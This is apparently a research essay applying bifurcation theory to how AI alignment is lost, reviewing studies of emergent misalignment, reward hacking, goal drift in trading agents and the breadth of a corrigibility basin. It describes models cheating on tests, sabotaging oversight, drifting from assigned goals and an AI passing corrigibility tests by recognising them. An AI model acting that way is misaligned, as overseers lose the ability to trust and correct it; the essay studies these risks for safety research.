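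Rao and colleagues tested for hysteresis by fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights on harmful, then harmless, then harmful financial advice, and also in the opposite order. At first, about 40 harmless examples seemed to realign the model, and further harmful training did not misalign it again, which suggested a strong effect of history. But the harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the realigned model could become misaligned again.

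Huang and colleagues found a different effect of training history. They trained models on one kind of data, reversed the effect with the opposite kind, and then returned to the first. The reversal was fast however long the first stage had lasted. In the third stage, among models with the same score, those that had spent longer in the first stage changed faster. For emergent misalignment, this means a model that behaves well again may relapse after only a few steps of harmful training.

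The score therefore doesn't capture the model's whole state, because the weights retain some effect of the earlier training. This is not evidence for a hard loss. Huang and colleagues measured how quickly models changed, and a system with a soft boundary would show the same memory if a slow internal variable had not yet settled. To test for a hard loss, they would need to train until the scores stopped changing and compare where models with different histories ended up.

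It is also unclear whether ordinary training pulls a model back to any target. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), further fine-tuning on harmless material left misalignment at roughly the level earlier training had produced. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, saw safety decline when they continued training on general instructions, and it declined faster in models with narrow safety training. If training on ordinary data leaves a model where it is, the model has no attractor in the relevant direction, and soft and hard loss do not apply until some pressure is added.

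### A direct test of the training path

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) compared two training paths that ended at the same value of β, an adjustable number in direct preference optimization. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A model with 7 billion weights trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 on the first path, and for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 on the second. The average score on logic questions over five runs was +0.29 on the first path and −0.12 on the second, where a positive score means that the model prefers correct answers.

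Pollanen calls this hysteresis, but the second path had twice as much training. A control run of 400 steps at 0.01 would show whether the extra steps caused the difference. The test also measures a capability, with only three logic questions, and not whether the model keeps its goals. (Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure, although in the standard derivation of the method it ties the model more closely to its starting point.)

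In the same study, Pollanen reports sharp transitions in a sweep over 13 values of β, with logic scores positive only in a narrow band. From β = 0.008 to 0.020, the scores were +0.16, −0.06, +0.04, +0.15, −0.04 and −0.02. These changes of sign could be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs was about 0.13 at β = 0.006, where Pollanen repeated the training five times. The scores more clearly rise from about −0.65 at low β to near zero and then fall to about −0.4, but this pattern does not require a jump.

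### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a faulty program pass its tests. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that training on episodes of reward hacking can make a model misaligned more generally.

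A simple calculation shows what to expect as cheating becomes more profitable. Suppose that a model can either solve a task honestly or cheat, and that cheating earns s more reward. Training often includes a penalty for departing from the original model. If the penalty is w times the usual measure of that departure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best trade-off is

odds of cheating = original odds × e^(s/w)

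With an original cheating rate of 0.1 per cent and w = 0.1, the best rate is 5 per cent at s = 0.4, 52 per cent at s = 0.7 and 96 per cent at s = 1. The best rate rises steeply but continuously, and each value of s has only one, so a model that always reached it would follow the same curve back down as s fell.

Real training may not reach the best rate, because the model learns only from answers it produces. A model that never happens to cheat cannot discover that cheating raises its score, and one that always cheats may not rediscover honest solutions after the scoring flaw is fixed. This could make the thresholds unequal in practice.

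The available studies mostly measure when cheating starts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), it began when the true reward stopped rising or started to fall. Some models cheated and others stayed honest, but this difference between models does not show that any one model has two stable behaviours. *SimHack* (2026) finds that the starting time depends on the training recipe and chance as well as on the model's initial tendency to cheat. Cheating starts earlier when the model gets more attempts at each task, as one would expect if it first has to discover the cheat by chance. Neither result is evidence for a soft or a hard loss. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to raise the reward for cheating, let training settle, and then lower it again.

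The link between cheating and wider misalignment is also a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Safety basins in weight space

Peng and colleagues introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They changed a model's weights by varying amounts and found a region around the original weights where the model stayed safe. *AsFT* (2025) defines this region as the set of weight changes, along two random directions, for which the attack success rate stays below a threshold.

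This definition does not involve motion. If someone shifts a model's weights, the model stays where it is, inside the region or outside, because nothing pushes it back. The region shows how much error the weights can tolerate, and it is not a basin of attraction, so even a very steep edge would not indicate whether the loss is soft or hard. To find a basin of attraction, one would have to shift the weights, resume the original safety training, and record which models return.

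*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much change to its weights a model can tolerate. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight of a model with 7 billion weights left its average safety score at 0.9 or higher. The paper also derives a guaranteed minimum level of safety after fine-tuning, which depends on how far the weights have moved and can be useful for small changes. But random noise rarely points in the few directions that affect safety most, and fine-tuning on harmful data may move the weights directly along them.

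### Adding an internal signal

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without training through steering, which adds a fixed signal to the model's internal activity while it runs. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62 per cent by strengthening a single feature. They also used steering to bring misaligned models almost back to normal. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a stronger signal produced more misalignment.

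These graded responses look soft, but their steepness depends on which parameter the experimenter varies. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), increasing the strength of the steering signal had an almost on/off effect, while applying the signal to more layers of the same model had a smooth effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that the response follows a tanh curve in a simplified model. A tanh curve can be steep even when there is no bifurcation.

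Steering experiments on separate questions also cannot detect hysteresis, because each answer starts afresh and the model returns to normal as soon as the steering signal is off. At high strengths, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the output degenerates, and the experimenter can no longer tell misaligned behaviour from broken text.

### Whether a deployed model has an attractor

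A general objection to describing deployed language models in terms of attractors is that they seem to have no persistent state that could return to a target. Their weights are usually fixed, and a new conversation carries nothing over from the last one. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) adds that researchers have no access to a deployed system's true state or to the rule that updates it, so the paper offers its own attractor account only as an interpretation.

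The reply is that a state does persist within a task. An agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps, reads its own earlier outputs and the results of its actions before it acts again. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) writes such a loop as

a(t+1) = LLM(P(a(t)))

where a is the text at a given step, P places it in a prompt, and LLM is the model's response. The state is this text together with whatever the agent has changed in its surroundings, such as files or investments. Since models usually choose tokens partly at random, the loop is noisy. The objection is therefore correct for isolated answers but not for agents on long tasks.

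*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) shows that a language-model feedback loop with fixed weights can have attractors in the strict sense. The loop feeds back the average of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. The control parameters are the strength of a steering signal and the temperature, which sets how even the probabilities are. The loop settles into repeating text or becomes chaotic.

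Both kinds of loss occur in this system. Some repeating texts disappear in folds, which is a hard loss, while others give way to nearby ones of twice the length, which is a soft one. Near four folds, Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how long the system would linger where the old attractor had been, and 42 of 48 predictions were correct to within one pass through the repeating text. Jones also proved that attracting cycles of two and three steps coexist at one setting, so the starting state determines which one appears. However, a repeating phrase is not a goal, and Jones notes that ordinary text generation is a different system from this one, which has a fixed prompt and retains only one averaged token.

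*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) studies a setting closer to ordinary use. A small commercial model continued its own text for 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted new text partway through to see whether the loop would stay in the same cluster of similar texts. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, so a change of cluster alone is weak evidence that the inserted text had an effect. Kaplanski therefore also counted the runs that left their cluster at the insertion and were still outside it at the end.

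When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, an insertion of 400 tokens had this lasting effect in 36 per cent of runs. When it kept everything, the share passed 50 per cent near 400 tokens and reached 75 to 80 per cent by 1,500. The memory rule therefore changes how large an insertion the loop can absorb, partly because a loop with limited memory discards the inserted text. These results concern disturbances of the state, which can have an outer limit whether the boundary is soft or hard. We still need to measure whether the insertion size needed for a lasting effect shrinks towards zero as some condition changes.

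### Goal drift in long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents in a simulated stock market the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. News and emails then pressed them towards the other goal. With a brief instruction to maximise profits, four models had average drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift). A more forceful instruction reduced drift considerably. Agents drifted more when they had first spent longer pursuing the other goal as a temporary step.

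The intermediate scores do not show that individual agents settled at intermediate behaviour. Arike and colleagues averaged over 20 runs, so a score of 0.5 could mean that half of the agents abandoned the goal completely while the other half kept to it. The score is also cumulative, so it rises gradually even after an abrupt switch. If an agent with the same budget at every step switches completely after step 15, its score is 0.25 at step 20 and 0.5 at step 30. The average curve would therefore look smooth even if every agent had switched abruptly.

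*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) replaced this score with one that measures the agent's current investments. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but seven other models, all released in 2025 or earlier, showed practically no drift. The seven then took over from GPT-4o-mini in a simulation where it had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal.

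For Qwen3-235B and Gemini, the same instructions and similar pressure led to different behaviour depending on the starting state. This is stronger evidence for a hard loss than any of the training studies provide, because hysteresis requires two stable behaviours under the same conditions. But the agents continued for only ten steps, and the drifted history came from a single run of GPT-4o-mini. The agents may have been imitating that history, and the imitation might have faded over a longer task.

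Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's assigned goal from profits to emissions after 15 steps. The agents could have chosen a mixed portfolio, but they almost always followed one goal or the other. The results therefore formed two clusters, though much of this split came from differences between models. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new one. Two clusters within a single model would be stronger evidence.

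Other studies point towards a soft loss. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that drift over many turns of conversation levels off, and that reminding the model of its goal lowers the level. Drift therefore persists at an intermediate level that depends on conditions. This need not involve a bifurcation, though, since a constant push against a restoring force also shifts a stable state. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents broke their instructions more often under pressure and, less consistently, as the task went on. These trends are compatible with either a soft or a hard loss.

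To test this directly, an experimenter would raise the pressure on one agent in small steps, wait at each level for its behaviour to settle, and then lower the pressure in the same steps. They would have to repeat the sweep with the agent's history shortened or removed to see how much of any hysteresis comes from the text it can still read. Unlike a sweep over training data, this would not require training a new model at every setting.

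## Is hard loss more dangerous?

Nobody yet knows which kind of loss trained systems face, so it is worth asking how much depends on the answer. Thompson and Sieber consider dangerous bifurcations the major concern for the climate, because the system jumps and does not return when people remove the cause. Applied to any system that holds a target, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

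1. After a hard loss the system can end up far from the target, however slightly the parameter crosses the boundary.
2. Calculations near the target do not show where the system will end up.
3. Putting the parameter back does not bring the target state back.
4. Tests near the target give little notice of the loss.
5. People therefore have less chance to see a small failure and correct it.

A hard loss can also end close to the old target, as it did in the example with −10,000r⁵. But unlike a soft loss, it doesn't guarantee that a small enough crossing produces only a small error.

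Both kinds of loss give the same warning beforehand, as recovery slows and fluctuations grow. They differ after the crossing. At μ = 0.0001, system A has a steady error of 0.01, and someone who finds it can take their time deciding what to do. System B's error also passes through 0.01, but it keeps growing. It takes about 3,400 units of time to go from there to 0.1, then only another 50 to reach infinity. A watchful operator can catch the escape early, but one who waits for an obvious failure has almost no time left.

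### Where the system ends up

Local analysis shows where a soft loss leads, because the system stays close to the old target. After a hard loss, the state leaves the region where the local equations are accurate, and its destination depends on the dynamics further out. Bifurcation theorists call a stability boundary dynamically definite if a system that crosses it can reach only one new attractor, and dynamically indefinite if it can reach more than one. To determine which kind a boundary is, they set the parameter exactly at the boundary and follow every path that leads away from the target.

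A fold is usually definite because it has a single escape path, so one simulation is enough to find where the state goes. A subcritical Hopf bifurcation can be indefinite. Suppose the target in system B lies between two other attractors, one on the left and one on the right, and the state falls to whichever is on its side when it reaches a distance of 0.5 from the target. At μ = 0.01, a state that starts 0.01 from the target takes 229 units of time, or about 36 turns, to get that far. If it starts 3 per cent further out at the same angle, it arrives half a turn earlier, on the opposite side, and falls to the other attractor.

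Crossing the boundary more gently makes the outcome harder to predict. At μ = 0.001 the state makes many more turns on its way out, and a 0.35 per cent difference in the starting distance is enough to reverse the outcome.

Even a fold can be indefinite if the system moves in discrete steps, as recurrent networks and language-model agents do. The state then jumps along the escape path instead of moving continuously, and the boundary between two other basins may cross that path. If it does, the basin the state lands in depends on exactly where the state was when the target disappeared.

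Local analysis can't identify the destination, but a simulation of the whole system sometimes can. It can in the grazing model, where bare ground is the only possible destination. At an indefinite boundary, a simulation can give only the probability of each destination, because nobody can measure the starting state precisely enough. For a language model, nobody has the equations needed to run such a simulation.

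### Undoing the change in time

The premise about reversal assumes that the system has already settled into another state. If the parameter goes back soon enough, the system may still be in the target state's basin of attraction and return to that state.

Take the fold dx/dt = μ + x², with μ resting at −m. The target is at −√m and the edge of its basin at +√m. Now let μ jump to +R, stay there for a time T and jump back. During the overshoot there is no equilibrium, and x moves steadily to the right. The system returns to its target if x is still below +√m when μ goes back, which requires

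T < (2/√R)·arctan(√(m/R))

If the overshoot is much smaller than m, the arctangent is close to π/2 and the condition becomes R × T² < π². An overshoot four times as large then leaves half as much time.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber had earlier found a law of the same form, in which size times duration squared equals a constant, for a parameter that rises and falls along a parabola. Their constant is 4 instead of π² because the gradual rise has already brought the target, and the state with it, close to the edge of the basin when the overshoot begins.

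Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, show that some large overshoots within this law's limit are unsafe. The exact formula above is their result for a sudden jump, and for m = 0.01 it gives these limits:

| Size of overshoot (R) | Longest safe duration | Duration by the law for small overshoots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 294 | 314 |
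| 0.001 | 80 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 15.7 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.1 |

For large overshoots, the condition approaches R × T < 2√m. Such an overshoot acts like a single push over a distance R × T, and the system survives if this distance is less than the basin's width, 2√m. The system's initial margin m therefore matters, although it does not appear in the law for small overshoots.

Enache and colleagues also derive bounds for other shapes of overshoot. For large overshoots, the safe duration scales as the overshoot's size raised to a power between −1/2 and −1, which depends on how quickly the parameter returns to its resting value. They warn that a temporary rise in global temperature past a climate threshold may be less safe than the earlier law suggests.

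Near a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, the time available to reverse a parameter change also depends on how far the system starts from its target state. After the step to μ = +0.01, the operator of system B had 196 units of time to put μ back when the initial deviation was 0.01, but would have had 426 if it had been 0.001.

Reversing a change can also cause a loss. *Tipping phenomena and points of no return in ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) studies a model of plants and herbivores. The herbivores thrive if plant growth speeds up slowly but die out if it speeds up quickly, because they feed poorly on overgrown plants. For each size and speed of change, the paper compares the outcomes when the change lasts and when it reverses. Reversal saves the system at "points of return" but not at "points of no return". In "points of return tipping", the system survives the change but not the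 reversal.

Suppose, for example, that a change of settings moves the target by 0.3 and widens its basin from 0.1 to 0.5 on either side. The state is then 0.3 from the new target, inside the wide basin, so it moves to the new target. Once it has settled there, a sudden reversal leaves it 0.3 from the old target, outside the narrow basin. A gradual reversal could have brought it back.

But a slower excursion is not always safer. For some excursions past a subcritical Hopf bifurcation and back, O'Keeffe and Wieczorek find that the system survives a fast excursion, loses its target in a slower one, survives a still slower one, and loses its target again in the slowest. They attribute the second survival to the delay before a system leaves its target after a Hopf bifurcation.

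### Restoring a trained system

Developers can save a copy of a model's state, which a farmer cannot do with a pasture. If training makes the model misaligned, they can load the earlier weights, which returns the model to the target state in one step, however wide the hysteresis is. They also have to remove whatever caused the loss, because past a hard boundary the old target no longer attracts, and the same training would lead away from it again. For a model that has only been trained and tested, hysteresis may therefore be little more than an inconvenience.

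This answer is much weaker for a deployed agent, because the agent's state includes its effects on its surroundings. Loading old weights does not recall an email, reverse a payment or delete copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Loading them also helps only if someone notices the failure and can still act.

The developers also need a sound copy to restore, and this can make a hard loss easier to repair than a soft one. If behaviour jumps between two saved copies, the earlier one is probably close to the target. But if behaviour has drifted for months, every recent copy contains some of the drift, and the developers have to work out how far back to go.

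### When a soft loss does more harm

A soft loss keeps the error small at first, but total harm also depends on how long the error lasts. If the rate of harm is proportional to the error, an error of 0.1 that lasts 10,000 units of time does as much harm as an error of 1 that lasts 1,000.

A gradual onset also makes the error more likely to last. Suppose that μ in system A rises by 0.0001 between checks, that the system settles each time, and that an alarm sounds if the error has grown by more than 0.02 since the previous check. After the boundary, the errors are 0.010, 0.014, 0.017 and so on. Each increase is smaller than the last, so the alarm never sounds, even when the error has reached 0.5.

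Better monitoring would solve this problem. An alarm that measured each error from the original target would sound at the fifth check, when the error was only 0.022. No alarm can keep the error small after a hard loss. A soft loss therefore has a real advantage, but only if someone measures the error from the original target and acts on it. People may decide that a small steady error isn't worth fixing and let μ keep rising.

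If operators get used to the drift, the soft loss may lead to a hard one. The actuator with an added cubic term drifted away from its target and then ran away at a fold. Its operators would reach that fold after a long record of harmless deviations. They would have been safer if they had stopped when the drift first appeared.

Some engineers want a hard loss. A circuit breaker cuts the current abruptly when it exceeds a limit, and does not reconnect when the demand for current falls. It has the jump and the hysteresis that are supposed to make hard loss dangerous, but it makes a house safer because its designers chose the state it jumps to. Likewise, if a language model suddenly produced nothing but gibberish, its developers would probably notice the same day and withdraw it.

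In an accidental hard loss, though, nobody has chosen where the system ends up, and a competent agent with a new goal may not look broken. Jeremy Gillen (2025) points out in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that if an AI with above-human ability came to prefer not to be corrected, it could still pass tests of its willingness to be corrected, as long as it knew they were tests. In that case even a large jump would be hard to notice.

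A hard loss is therefore worse mainly when the system jumps to a harmful state, when nobody can undo the effects, and when someone would have acted on a smaller failure. If nobody would have acted, a soft loss only delays the harm.

### Does willingness to be corrected have a broad basin?

A corrigible AI is willing to be corrected. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built it properly, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He claims that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so an AI that is corrigible enough tends to become more corrigible.

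The claim rests on what an AI would want from its successors. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so they would pass on any errors in those preferences. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share the preferences of its overseer, the person or group it answers to. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows the overseer would want it to learn them better. Developers then need to get only close enough to corrigibility for this process to correct the remaining errors. Christiano compares this series of AI systems to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, where a misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

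Christiano also limits his claim in several ways. The agent manages gradual drift in its values unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility. The claim is about agents that act on the overseer's short-term preferences, which usually include being able to switch the agent off. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values is much more fragile, since a slight difference in values would make them adversaries. Some small changes to a mind would still make it stop being corrigible, so developers have to design systems whose successors are unlikely to have such changes.

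Max Harms makes a similar argument in *0. CAST* (2024) for an AI whose only goal is corrigibility. A nearly corrigible AI would help its developers correct it and so become fully corrigible over time. Harms calls this a path to safe superintelligence only if the effect is strong enough. He also disagrees with Christiano's view that corrigibility would emerge by itself from training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences.

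A target is unstable if deviations from it grow in even one direction, and a model with billions of weights can change in billions of directions. This is a difficulty for the claim but does not refute it, because training and redesign may move a model along only a few of those directions. Someone would still have to show that the likely changes are among those that get corrected.

Gillen doubts that the correcting force would last. Shipbuilders who can test only on a lake can fix every leak they find there and still not know whether the ship would survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI faces the equivalent of that storm once it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Testing and fixing removes the visible faults early and then runs out of what Gillen calls "fuel". Training against a bad behaviour may also hide a fault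 instead of removing it. In dynamical terms, the target state does not attract the system along a direction where its faults do not show, because nothing pushes the system back.

A reader of Gillen's essay replies that developers can extend their tests gradually, as shipbuilders might first go to sea for half an hour on a calm day. The reader adds that a nearly aligned AI would do more of the correcting as it became more capable, and that people and AI together need only make progress on average. Gillen considers gradual testing in the essay and expects little from it, because an AI at that level may recognise the tests and because patches can remove the evidence of a fault. Both positions are forecasts that depend on how well developers will understand the faults they find.

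In another exchange relevant to soft and hard loss, a reader asks why an AI that was beginning to go wrong could not notice this and report it. Gillen answers that most of the examples that come to mind are abrupt. For instance, people who realise that they do not endorse a habit usually do so all at once. But Gillen accepts that some changes would be gradual enough to report. Another reader points out that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen agrees that this is a decent comparison, with the developers in the role of the pastor, and that the pastor can sometimes intervene. These comparisons are with people, so they are weak evidence about what an AI would do.

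### A threshold that can move

If correction reinforces itself only once an AI is close enough to corrigibility, there is a threshold between AIs that become more corrigible and AIs that become less so. In dynamical terms, the threshold is an unstable state. A change in conditions could move it towards the target until the target's basin of attraction closed, which would be a hard loss. This is an inference from Christiano's claim, and a simple model shows what the inference assumes.

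Let x be the distance from full corrigibility, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that errors lead to further errors at rate g, that developers try to correct them at rate c, and that the AI accepts a share 1 − x² of the corrections. Then

dx/dt = gx − cx(1 − x²) = (g − c)x + cx³

This is the subcritical pitchfork, with μ = g − c. The threshold is at x = √(1 − g/c). If correction is five times as fast as error growth, the threshold is at 0.89 and the basin is broad, as Christiano expects. The threshold falls to 0.32 when g/c is 0.9 and to 0.10 when g/c is 0.99. Once g exceeds c, even a nearly corrigible AI moves to x = 1, where it accepts no corrections. Restoring the old level of oversight would not bring it back, because it would refuse the extra corrections too.

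A basin that is broad today could thus narrow later. If each AI made larger changes to the next one, g might rise. Gillen's objection appears in this model as a fall in c, which might happen if developers ran out of faults they could see.

The result depends heavily on how correction changes with distance. Large departures from corrigibility may be easier to see than small ones. If this multiplies the rate of attempted correction by 1 + 2x², the equation becomes

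dx/dt = (g − c)x − cx³ + 2cx⁵

and the loss at g = c is soft. When g is 1 per cent above c, the AI settles at x = 0.10, where developers can still correct it. When g is 12.5 per cent above c, it meets the edge of its basin at x = 0.5, and the loss is hard after all. For the first loss to be hard, willingness to accept correction has to fall faster than detection improves.

The threshold might also stay fixed. If an AI accepted every correction up to x = 0.5 and none beyond, its basin would stay the same width until g reached c, then vanish all at once. Measuring the width would give no warning, although recovery from small deviations would still slow down.

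The model also assumes that one number can describe corrigibility, that AI systems change in small steps, and that a fully corrigible AI introduces no errors. If every new version introduced some new errors, the target would merge with the threshold in a fold bifurcation before g reached c.

Nobody has measured g, c or the share of corrections that an AI accepts at different distances. A developer could begin by training versions of a model that resist correction to different degrees, applying the same correction procedure to each, and recording which end up corrigible. Repeating the experiment with weaker oversight would show whether the dividing line moves towards the target.
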